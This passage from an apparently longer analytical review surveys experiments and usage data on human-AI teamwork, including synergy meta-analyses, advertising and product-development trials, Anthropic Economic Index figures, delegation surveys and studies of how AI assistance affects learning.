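Vaccaro and colleagues use *human augmentation* to mean that the person and the AI together do better than the person alone, and *human-AI synergy* to mean that they do better than either alone. If a doctor gets 70 per cent of diagnoses right, the AI gets 80 and the two together get 76, there is augmentation but no synergy, and patients would have been better off with the AI's diagnoses. The STS Roundtable handout also required synergy for joint optimisation, which is a demanding standard.

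Where the law or safety requires a person to decide, the AI can't decide alone, so augmentation is the useful measure. A manager who is free to use either the person or the AI alone needs to know about synergy.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the team's average score minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

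| Comparison, from Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person is better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
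| The same, where the AI is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The result for creation tasks looks encouraging, but it is based on only 34 of the 370 effect sizes, and its confidence interval includes zero. Creation tasks did significantly better than decision tasks, but this does not show that they produce synergy.

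### Knowing when to trust the AI

The last two rows of the table show the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
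| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A little arithmetic shows how well people must have chosen between their own answer and the AI's. Suppose the person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and that their mistakes are independent. If both are right, the team is right, and if both are wrong, the team is wrong. The person's judgement matters only when exactly one of them is right. If she then picks the right answer with probability *q*, the team's accuracy is

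*ha* + *q*[*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)].

For the hotel reviews this is about 0.40 + 0.48*q*. To match the AI's 73 per cent, people had to pick the right answer in 69 per cent of the cases that depended on them. Their actual overall accuracy of 69 per cent implies that they did so in only about 60 per cent of those cases, not much better than chance. With the birds, they needed 61 per cent to match their own unaided score and managed about 86. These figures are rough, because real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, but they fit the explanation well. The two tasks required similar accuracy on the cases that depended on people, and people did much better on those cases in the bird task, where they knew more.

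In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. An alternative is to split the task in advance and give the AI only the parts it does better. Just three experiments tried this. Their average synergy was positive (0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't establish whether splitting the task helps or hurts.

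### What two years of newer work changed

People can hardly learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them whether its answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study had one session, 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on outcomes. Only ten papers included any condition with feedback.

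Synergy averaged 0.12 in conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations alone may make bad advice sound convincing, while feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. But the result for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 effect sizes, and no experiment had given feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked for twelve such differences and found that synergy was higher with feedback each time, but they call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

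The 2024 analysis also dealt mostly with older AI, such as programs that classify images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier set. As in the 2024 analysis, teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

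Two findings differ from the 2024 analysis. Dividing sub-tasks between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both measures, whereas the earlier analysis found no significant effect. Explanations by the AI were now associated with greater augmentation. Both findings are exploratory. The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and teams that divided the work may have had more suitable tasks.

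The loss against the better partner also rests on a small part of the evidence. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how the AI did alone, so we can't know from the rest whether the person improved on the AI's work. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained significant.

AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for this update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. A second AI model checked further samples and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers, though it might miss some of the same errors as the first. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, which is slow to appear, so many of the experiments presumably used models that are now well out of date.

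### Advertisements made with a person or an AI

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) recorded every message and edit while 2,234 people made advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned 1,258 participants to work with an AI agent and 976 to work with another person. Each pair had 40 minutes in a shared online workspace with a chat window. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate pictures, but only people could submit a finished advertisement. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Of those paired with an AI who answered a later question about their partner, 94.5 per cent guessed correctly.

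The participants produced 11,024 advertisements, which 1,168 other people then rated on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Person with AI, compared with two people |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 50% more |
| Quality of the text | 0.32 points higher |
| Quality of the image | 0.14 points lower |
| Raters' own likelihood of clicking | No clear difference |
| Variety of the text | Lower |
| Messages sent by each participant | 56% more |
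| Direct edits to the text by each participant | 73% fewer |
| Share of the text written by the partner | 58%, against 50% |

The 50 per cent gain in output is per person, comparing someone working with an AI to each member of a human pair, so one person with an AI makes three-quarters as many advertisements as the pair. An employer would get more advertisements for each salary but fewer from each team. Ju and Aral had no participants who worked alone, so the 50 per cent doesn't measure the benefit of having an AI over working without one. Some of the gain may come from not having to wait for a colleague, since both people in a human pair had to confirm each submission, while a person with an AI could submit whenever she liked.

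The better text and poorer images illustrate what researchers call the *jagged frontier* of AI ability, where AI improves people's work on some tasks and makes it worse on others. This makes function allocation harder, because an analyst who has seen an agent write a good paragraph can't infer that it will choose a good chart.

To measure variety, Ju and Aral converted each advertisement's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated its distance from its group's average. The texts made with AI were more alike. This is unsurprising, since one model helped write all of them, but it could be a problem for a company that wants twenty different ideas for a campaign.

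The ratings might not reflect what customers do, so Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X early in 2025. The advertisements received about 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks, and those from the two kinds of team did about equally well. Advertisements with better-rated text got more clicks, about 3.5 per cent more for each extra point of quality, and people then spent longer reading the report.

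Ju and Aral argue that the AI's strength in text and weakness in images offset each other. For clicks, their figures don't support this, because image quality made almost no difference to the click rate. A simpler explanation is that the benefit of better text was too small to detect. A text advantage of 0.32 points should raise clicks by about one per cent, but the results are consistent with anything from about 6 per cent fewer clicks to 4 per cent more.

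### What was random and what was not

Ju and Aral randomly assigned each participant's type of partner, so they can attribute the differences in the table to the partner. Participants decided for themselves how to talk to the AI and how much work to leave to it, so findings about those choices are correlations. Ju and Aral acknowledge this in their limitations section, although they write in the abstract that task-oriented communication "produced" better results.

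People who left more of the writing to the AI got higher ratings for their advertisements' text, but not clearly for the images. They also made fewer advertisements, and the ones they made were more alike. The link with text quality was weak, as a person who left ten percentage points more of the text to the AI scored only about 0.03 points higher. Good text may also lead people to delegate, because people who had just praised the AI's work let it write a larger share over the next few minutes.

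The 17 per cent increase in delegation is also less informative than it sounds. It means that the AI wrote 58 per cent of the text, 17 per cent more than the average share that people in human pairs leave to their partners. That average has to be 50 per cent, because whatever one person doesn't write, the other does. The experiment didn't find that people became more willing to delegate than they had been before.

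Participants working with an AI sent a larger share of messages about the task, and fewer friendly or emotional ones, than those working with another person. In human pairs, a larger share of friendly and emotional messages was associated with more advertisements, while with an AI it was associated with lower-rated ones. This may be because chatting builds trust between people but only takes up time with an AI. The claimed benefit of sticking to the task is very small for output, however. By the paper's estimates, a participant who sent the AI only messages about the task would make about half an advertisement more than one who sent no such messages. The association with quality is somewhat stronger.

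### A day of product development at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, spent a day on real problems from their own business units, such as ideas for new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Every pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development. Experts who didn't know how anyone had worked then scored the proposals.

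| Condition | Proposals | Quality, in standard deviations above a person alone without AI | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Person alone, with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague to a person who already had AI made almost no difference to average quality. Pairs with AI may have produced more proposals in the top tenth than individuals with AI, but the difference just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.061). Pairs with AI averaged 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, which could easily be chance (p = 0.242).

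Participants with AI also got an hour of training in how to use it, so the experiment tested the combined effect of the tool and the training. A sensible company would also provide training when introducing such a tool. The training probably wasn't decisive, because participants who ignored the recommended prompts did as well as those who used them.

The AI changed the content of proposals as well as their quality. Among people working alone without AI, commercial staff suggested mostly commercial ideas and research staff suggested more technical ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Pairs without AI tended to produce either a technical or a commercial proposal, perhaps because one member dominated, while pairs with AI produced more proposals in between.

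Dell’Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI helped people reason across the boundaries of their own profession. It did help them submit more balanced proposals, but many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences, so the balance may have come from the AI. A chemist who submits a sound marketing plan hasn't necessarily learned to judge one, and if she can't, she has outsourced that part of the job. The experiment didn't test what people could do afterwards without the tool. The AI-assisted proposals were also more similar to one another, as the advertisements had been.

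People who rarely worked on new products scored 0.32 standard deviations higher when working alone with AI than similar people without it, but they gained almost nothing from working in pairs without AI. People who regularly did such work gained at least as much from AI, scoring 0.43 standard deviations above similar people without it. A company may like a tool that helps inexperienced staff more than a second inexperienced colleague does, but those staff are probably also less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

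Because the experiment had several steps, Dell'Acqua and colleagues could see where the improvement arose. Each person or pair wrote five ideas, then picked one and developed it. AI made the five ideas better on average. But pairs without AI picked their own best idea about half the time, while participants with AI did so only about 37 per cent of the time. Random picks would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Those with AI still ended up with better ideas because they were choosing from a better list. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that an agreeable AI may weaken people's judgement, or that people know ideas less well when an AI helped to write them. Both explanations fit the worry that checking gets harder as a person does less of the work. It is also possible that people didn't ask the AI to help them choose.

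The study has limits despite its size. The pairs were mostly strangers who worked together by video for one day, so they had no time to develop the habits that distinguished the two composite panels at Durham. Procter & Gamble had given money to the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work, four of the co-authors are its employees, and another had been its paid consultant. The researchers report that they kept full intellectual independence.

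### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

Not everyone at Procter & Gamble relied heavily on the AI's text. Some participants kept none of its sentences and used it only to explore or test ideas. Randazzo and colleagues looked at such differences among 244 management consultants who worked on a business problem with GPT-4, and sorted them into three groups:

- **Cyborgs**, 60 per cent, worked back and forth with the AI throughout the task, questioning its answers and building on them.
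- **Centaurs**, 14 per cent, kept control of the problem and used the AI for selected parts of it.
- **Self-automators**, 27 per cent, handed over most of the task and accepted the result with little change.

The researchers concluded that cyborgs became more skilled at using AI and centaurs more skilled in their own field, while self-automators gained little of either. This is plausible, since people tend to get better at what they practise. But the consultants chose how to work, and those curious about AI may be more likely to become cyborgs, while those who already know the field well may find it easier to become centaurs. To show that the mode itself caused the differences, researchers would have to assign people to modes at random.

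The three names describe how people behave, so they don't correspond neatly to co-development, delegation and outsourcing, which also depend on what people know. A centaur is usually delegating. A self-automator is delegating carelessly if they could have judged the answer but didn't, and outsourcing if they couldn't have. A cyborg is co-developing only if they understand more by the end.

### The AI's ability or the way of working

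| Study | What the researchers assigned | What participants chose | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and Aral | A human or an AI partner | How to communicate and how much to delegate | People alone and AI alone |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | AI or no AI, colleague or no colleague | How to use the AI | AI alone |
| The 244 consultants | The AI model | Their mode of working | Random assignment to modes |

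Some of these results mainly reflect what the AI could do. GPT-4o wrote better than it judged pictures, and GPT-4 improved people's first ideas. These findings will probably become outdated quickly, and Ju and Aral expect AI to get better at choosing images. The results on communication, delegation and the three modes are about how people and AI worked together, so they could well outlast any one model. The evidence for them is weaker, though, because nobody assigned these ways of working at random.

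Even randomised comparisons don't separate these effects cleanly, because giving someone an AI partner changes both the ability available to the team and how the person behaves. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI raised the quality of solo work by 0.37 standard deviations and that of pairs by 0.15. They suggest that roughly 40 per cent of the solo gain comes from better individual work and 60 per cent from the AI doing what a colleague would have done. But the gain for pairs could be due to chance, so the split could be very different. Ju and Aral propose a better method, varying the AI's ability while keeping the type of partner the same. The experiment with an adviser, a coach and a delegate instead kept the AI the same and changed its role.

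Neither large experiment measured the AI alone, so they can show what AI adds to people's work but not what people add to the AI's. This matters more as AI improves. Suppose the AI that spots fake hotel reviews rises from 73 to 90 per cent accuracy, while people stay at 55 per cent alone and still pick the right answer in only 60 per cent of the cases where they and the AI disagree. By the earlier formula, the team would improve from 69 to 77 per cent. Its lead over people alone would grow, but it would be 13 points behind the AI instead of 4. To match the AI, people would have to pick correctly in 88 per cent of those disagreements, or stop checking every answer and work on a part of the job that the AI can't do.

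## How people divide work with AI in practice

In most experiments, researchers choose the task, whereas records of ordinary use show which tasks people bring to AI themselves and how much of the work they leave to it. Anthropic has published such records since February 2025 in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports based on samples of conversations with its model Claude. Claude itself reads and sorts the anonymised conversations.

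### Five kinds of interaction

The index distinguishes five kinds of interaction and groups them as automation, where the aim is to get a task done, or augmentation, where the person and Claude work together. Some conversations fit none of the five.

| Kind | Group | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Gives Claude a task, with very little back-and-forth | "Translate this document" |
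| Feedback loop | Automation | Has Claude do the task and tells it what to change | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works through a task together with Claude | An analyst and Claude take turns redrafting a paragraph |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | She asks what a confidence interval is |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on her own work | She pastes in her finished brief and asks for its weak points |

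The first two examples come from Anthropic, and the other three are invented. A feedback loop, which counts as automation, can be hard to tell from task iteration, which counts as augmentation. Someone who asks for three rounds of changes to an email might be doing either, so the totals depend partly on how Claude classifies such cases.

A highly automated task can leave Claude little to decide. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of translating a paragraph into French. Like "cyborg", "centaur" and "self-automator", the labels "automation" and "augmentation" describe how people behave rather than what they know. Automation can therefore be either delegation or outsourcing, and augmentation isn't necessarily co-development.

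### Chat since 2025

Anthropic's first report, in February 2025, put augmentation at 57 per cent and automation at 43. Appel and colleagues later gave slightly lower shares for the same period, apparently because they included conversations that fit neither group. Their figures for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, are as follows, with the August totals worked out from the changes they report:

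| Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

In Anthropic's September report (2025), automation had overtaken augmentation and users seemed to be quickly learning to hand over whole tasks, but much of the change had reversed three months later. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as a memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate. They also used a newer Claude model to sort the November conversations. They say that changing the model usually has a modest effect, but a modest effect could explain some or all of a five-percentage-point shift.

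Appel and colleagues still see an underlying trend towards automation, because its share was higher in November than in January. The next report gives this little support, since Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation on Claude.ai had risen slightly again in conversations from February 2026, as learning and validation increased. The June report gives no new overall share in its main text, and Anthropic's page for the index was still dated 26 June in mid-November 2026.

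The rise in February does not necessarily mean that people were collaborating more on their work. Personal use grew from 35 to 42 per cent of conversations over those three months, and more people asked simple factual questions, for example about sports results. These questions would probably count as learning, and therefore as augmentation. Coding was also moving from the chat service to more automated tools, so the chat figures could stay level while people handed over more of their work elsewhere.

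### Programs and agents

Companies can also build Claude into their own software through its application programming interface (API), for example to sort emails or process invoices. In November 2025, about three-quarters of API traffic was automated. Directive use alone made up 64 per cent of all API traffic, twice its share in chat.

These figures may overstate how much firms leave to Claude. Each API record in the sample contains a single request and its answer, with no link to earlier ones, so some requests that look directive may come from the middle of a long collaboration. In February 2026, Anthropic found that automation in the API had fallen sharply. By then a large share of the traffic came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which splits a job into many small requests. The fall may reflect how Claude Code divides jobs more than how people share work with AI.

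In June, Anthropic compared Claude Code with chat and Cowork, another of its products for longer tasks. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher. About two-thirds of the difference arose because users delegated more of the same kinds of task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's model types, so the product seems to matter as well as the model. But people who prefer to delegate may choose Claude Code.

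*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, much as the developers on Reddit did.

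### New and experienced users

On Claude.ai, experienced users seem to hand over less to AI than newer ones. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate on a task and much less likely to give a directive instruction. They were also 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work.

Anthropic found that the experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points among users doing the same narrow kind of task, and 4 after Anthropic also adjusted for country, model and purpose. This is consistent with people learning to use AI well, and perhaps with iteration producing better results. But early users may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got poor results may have left before February. Another limitation is that Claude judged which conversations had succeeded. Some experienced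 users may also have moved their delegated work to Claude Code, which would make them look more collaborative in chat than they are overall.

### What the records leave out

A transcript ends with Claude's last answer. It would be the same whether the education analyst then checked Claude's summary of a study against the original, pasted it into her brief unread, or threw it away. She might also turn to a colleague or another company's AI next, and Anthropic would see neither conversation.

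The records don't show whether she understood the summary either. The closest measure is Claude's estimate of whether the user could have done the task without AI. In November 2025, Claude estimated that the user could have done so in 88 per cent of conversations overall and 82 per cent of requests for software development. If this is roughly right, most people who used Claude in chat weren't outsourcing, because they could have done the work themselves. But Claude has to guess the user's abilities from a few messages, and a person who could do the work may still accept a bad answer without checking it.

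Appel and colleagues checked this and other new measures against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts from users who had sent feedback. They claim only that the measures are directionally accurate, not exact.

### What people say they want

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI system to do if it could do them completely. This wording separates what people want from what they think AI can do. Each person rated nine of the survey's 45 scenarios, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life.

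Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent. Their answers varied widely by area. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication and 1.96 for workplace and professional tasks. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51, and nearly a third of respondents wanted no AI in that area.

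Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of wanting more automation. People also wanted more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they feared their lives would become less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for the other factors.

They conclude that many people want *bounded autonomy*, in which AI does much of a task alone while the person keeps authority over important decisions. One respondent, for example, wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any. They base this conclusion on 2,156 usable written answers about how the AI should do the task. In 66 per cent of the answers, people asked for help or collaboration, in 48 per cent they asked the AI to carry out the task, and in about a quarter they asked for both.

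Only 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly mentioned review, approval or some other form of human control, which is weak evidence that people commonly want bounded autonomy. Some respondents may have taken such control for granted, since Wheeler and colleagues didn't ask about it. They also put the question only to people who wanted at least some AI involvement, and one researcher coded all the answers. The ratings better support a weaker claim, that most people want AI to do part of the work. Respondents trusted a human-AI team about as much as a human worker, and trusted both more than an AI agent alone.

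The respondents had all used AI before, and 62 per cent had a positive attitude towards it. They were also judging imaginary agents, so their preferences might change after a real one made a mistake. Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users found similarly mixed wishes. When asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, over half described work that still matters, often done together with AI, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts.

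### What AI models judge possible

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) estimates how much work people could hand over to the AI agents available in October 2026. The estimates come from two Claude models' ratings of 18,796 task statements in O\*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves, rather than from observing agents do the tasks.

| Level | What an agent could do | Share of tasks |
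|---|---|---|
| No meaningful role | No substantial part of the task | 25.9% |
| Augmentation | Assist step by step while a person does the task | 24.1% |
| Partial delegation | Carry out substantial steps alone, with a person doing an essential step or reviewing the result | 47.6% |
| Full delegation | Complete the whole task from a goal | 2.4% |

The models also recorded what prevents full delegation. A task may need a body, a legally accountable person, trust built face to face, or access to systems and places an agent wouldn't normally reach. The main barrier is physical in manual jobs and most often access in office jobs. Employers could change access without waiting for better AI.

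The figure for full delegation is conservative, because Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used the lower rating whenever the two models disagreed, which happened for about a third of the tasks. Human raters led by Jiménez Londoño also rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers, and judged that 50 could be fully delegated. The models' combined rating for 42 of those 50 was partial delegation, and the disagreement was almost entirely about whether someone still had to check the result.

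The ratings also depend on the prompt. With a neutral prompt, the main rating model rated 37.6 per cent of a sample of 1,500 tasks at partial delegation or above. The share rose to 56.8 per cent when the prompt described the model as a coding agent with tools. The order of occupations is more trustworthy than the percentages because it closely matches earlier rankings of how much AI could affect each job.

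### Use, preference and possibility compared

| | Observed use | Preference | Judged possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the judgement | Claude, from transcripts | 289 American adults | Two Claude models |
| What they judged | Conversations | Everyday and work scenarios | Tasks from an occupational database |
| Closest to handing over everything | 32% directive in chat, 64% in the API | 15.0% | 2.4% |
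| No role for AI | Not recorded | 16.0% | 25.9% |

The figures in the third row contradict each other less than they seem to, because a conversation usually covers much less work than an occupational task. O\*NET, for example, counts planning, arranging and selling whole tours as a single task for travel agents. A travel agent might give Claude five directive instructions and still do most of that task herself. Preferences and judgements of what is possible agree more closely, with about 70 per cent of the answers in each falling between no role for AI and complete delegation.

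All three kinds of evidence suggest that routine office work is the easiest to hand over. Among people who described how AI should schedule appointments, 77 per cent wanted it to carry out the task. In the delegability index, full delegation appears mainly in clerical jobs. Office and administrative tasks rose by 3 percentage points to 13 per cent of Claude's API traffic between August and November 2025.

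Across occupations, ratings of how easily work can be delegated correlate with observed use of Claude at 0.69 (1 would be a perfect correlation). This is fairly strong, but Anthropic's models produced the ratings, and the usage data come from conversations with Anthropic's users. If Claude is good at coding and also rates coding as easy to delegate, the two measures will agree to some extent whether or not other companies' agents are equally good at it.

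Managers use AI for much less of their work than the ratings suggest they could. The rating models classed 82 per cent of managers' work as at least partly delegable. Yet management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions, although managers were 23 per cent of the respondents in Anthropic's survey. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude mostly for other tasks, and many respondents said that AI lacks the judgement and the ability to manage people that their jobs require. The rating models similarly marked about half of managers' work as depending on trust, but this ruled out only full delegation, not partial delegation.

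Emotional support belongs to the area where people least want automation, yet conversations with Claude shift towards it at weekends. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because someone can talk to Claude about a bad week without delegating anything to it. In the preference study, 92 per cent of those who described how AI should help with emotional distress asked for support or collaboration, and one wanted "a sounding board".

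The conflict over paid work is harder to explain away. Survey respondents wanted less automation of workplace tasks than of travel or communication, yet API traffic is mostly automated, and about three-quarters of it is for work. The survey asked individuals what they would choose for themselves, but companies usually decide whether to build Claude into their software. Their employees may have had no say in which tasks they kept.

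## What happens to people's skills

An employee whose company automates one of her tasks may slowly lose the ability to do it, and a trainee who joins later may never acquire it. Co-development is supposed to build people's abilities and outsourcing to wear them down. To find out whether they do, researchers have to measure three outcomes separately:

- **Performance with AI.** How good is the brief that the education analyst writes with her agent?
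- **Performance after AI is removed.** How good is her next brief if she has to write it alone?
- **Ability to judge AI's work.** If the agent misreads a study, does she notice?

Most experiments on human-AI teams measured only how well people performed with AI, which can be a misleading guide to how well they perform without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, and some asked an AI for help. The scores of those who asked overestimated how well they did afterwards on their own, when they solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. But participants chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often.

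### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, including a timer that keeps printing the seconds while other functions run. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors.

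The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, although 4.15 is about 15 per cent of 27. The AI didn't clearly make people faster (p = 0.39), because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. It did help people finish, since four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second program and nobody with AI did.

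The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which come closest to testing whether someone could judge AI's work. This may be because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what caused them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into only one. However, Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown by question type, and a quiz question about faulty code is only a rough substitute for reviewing a program that an agent has written.

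They also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
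| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people in the top row worked almost exactly like those who had the AI write everything, except that they then asked about the code, and they scored more than twice as high. There were only two of them, so this is weak support for co-development. The researchers also randomised only access to the AI. People chose how to use it, and someone who asks good questions might have scored well anyway. The consultants called self-automators, who seemed to gain little skill, also chose how to use AI. The bottom row shows that a long exchange with an AI doesn't guarantee that the person learns from it.

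The programmers had little reason to learn, since Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible, and most would presumably never use Trio again. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic, which supported the study through a fellowship programme, describes them as "mostly junior". The programmers without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so experience didn't obviously protect people who were learning something new. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents leave people less to do, but they didn't test this.

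### One model with two sets of instructions

To find out whether the way people use AI affects what they learn, researchers have to influence how people use it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The school had placed pupils in classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without notes or AI. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

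The conditions differed only during practice. Some classes had just their notes and textbooks. Others used GPT Base, a GPT-4 assistant that usually gave pupils the answer if they asked. The remaining classes used GPT Tutor, which had the same model and chat window but was instructed to ask pupils for their working, give hints, and never give a full solution. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

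An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Condition | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base, compared with textbooks | +0.14 (48% higher) | −0.05 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor, compared with textbooks | +0.36 (127% higher) | −0.004 (no clear difference) |

Comparing GPT Base with textbooks tests the effect of access to AI. Comparing the two assistants comes closer to testing the effect of design than any other study here, because both groups used the same model, laptops and exercises and had the same amount of time. Pupils didn't choose their assistant, so differences in diligence can't easily explain the result, though they might explain the differences between Shen and Tamkin's six groups.

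GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the right ones, so the comparison still doesn't show which of these mattered. GPT Base was correct only 51 per cent of the time, so it might have done harm by teaching wrong methods. But Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that pupils did worse in the exam on the types of problem where GPT Base tended to reason wrongly. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and they think it more likely that pupils copied answers and so missed the practice.

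The pupils also did little to check those answers. GPT Base's arithmetic mistakes lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, even though the arithmetic mistakes should have been easier to catch. Pupils may have been unable to spot mistakes or unwilling to look for them. Those with GPT Base didn't realise they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't.

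This is good evidence that an assistant that gives answers can hinder learning and that a different design can prevent most of the harm. It is much weaker evidence that working closely with AI builds ability, because pupils with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as those with a textbook but did no better in the exam. Tutoring also differs from co-development because the teachers had already set the goal and knew the answers.

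### Experiments with newer systems

In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned online participants to work through twelve fraction problems with or without AI. Everyone then did three more without help. Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent for the others. The researchers used GPT-5 and gave it the correct solutions, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the results.

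That gap is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI, but those with AI could stay in by copying answers. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they based exclusions on a short test given before the practice. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 against 77 per cent, p = 0.019), and people who had used AI were no longer clearly more likely to skip problems. Six points is still notable after a session of about 15 minutes. Some of the difference may reflect lower motivation, because pay didn't depend on correct answers and they removed the AI without warning.

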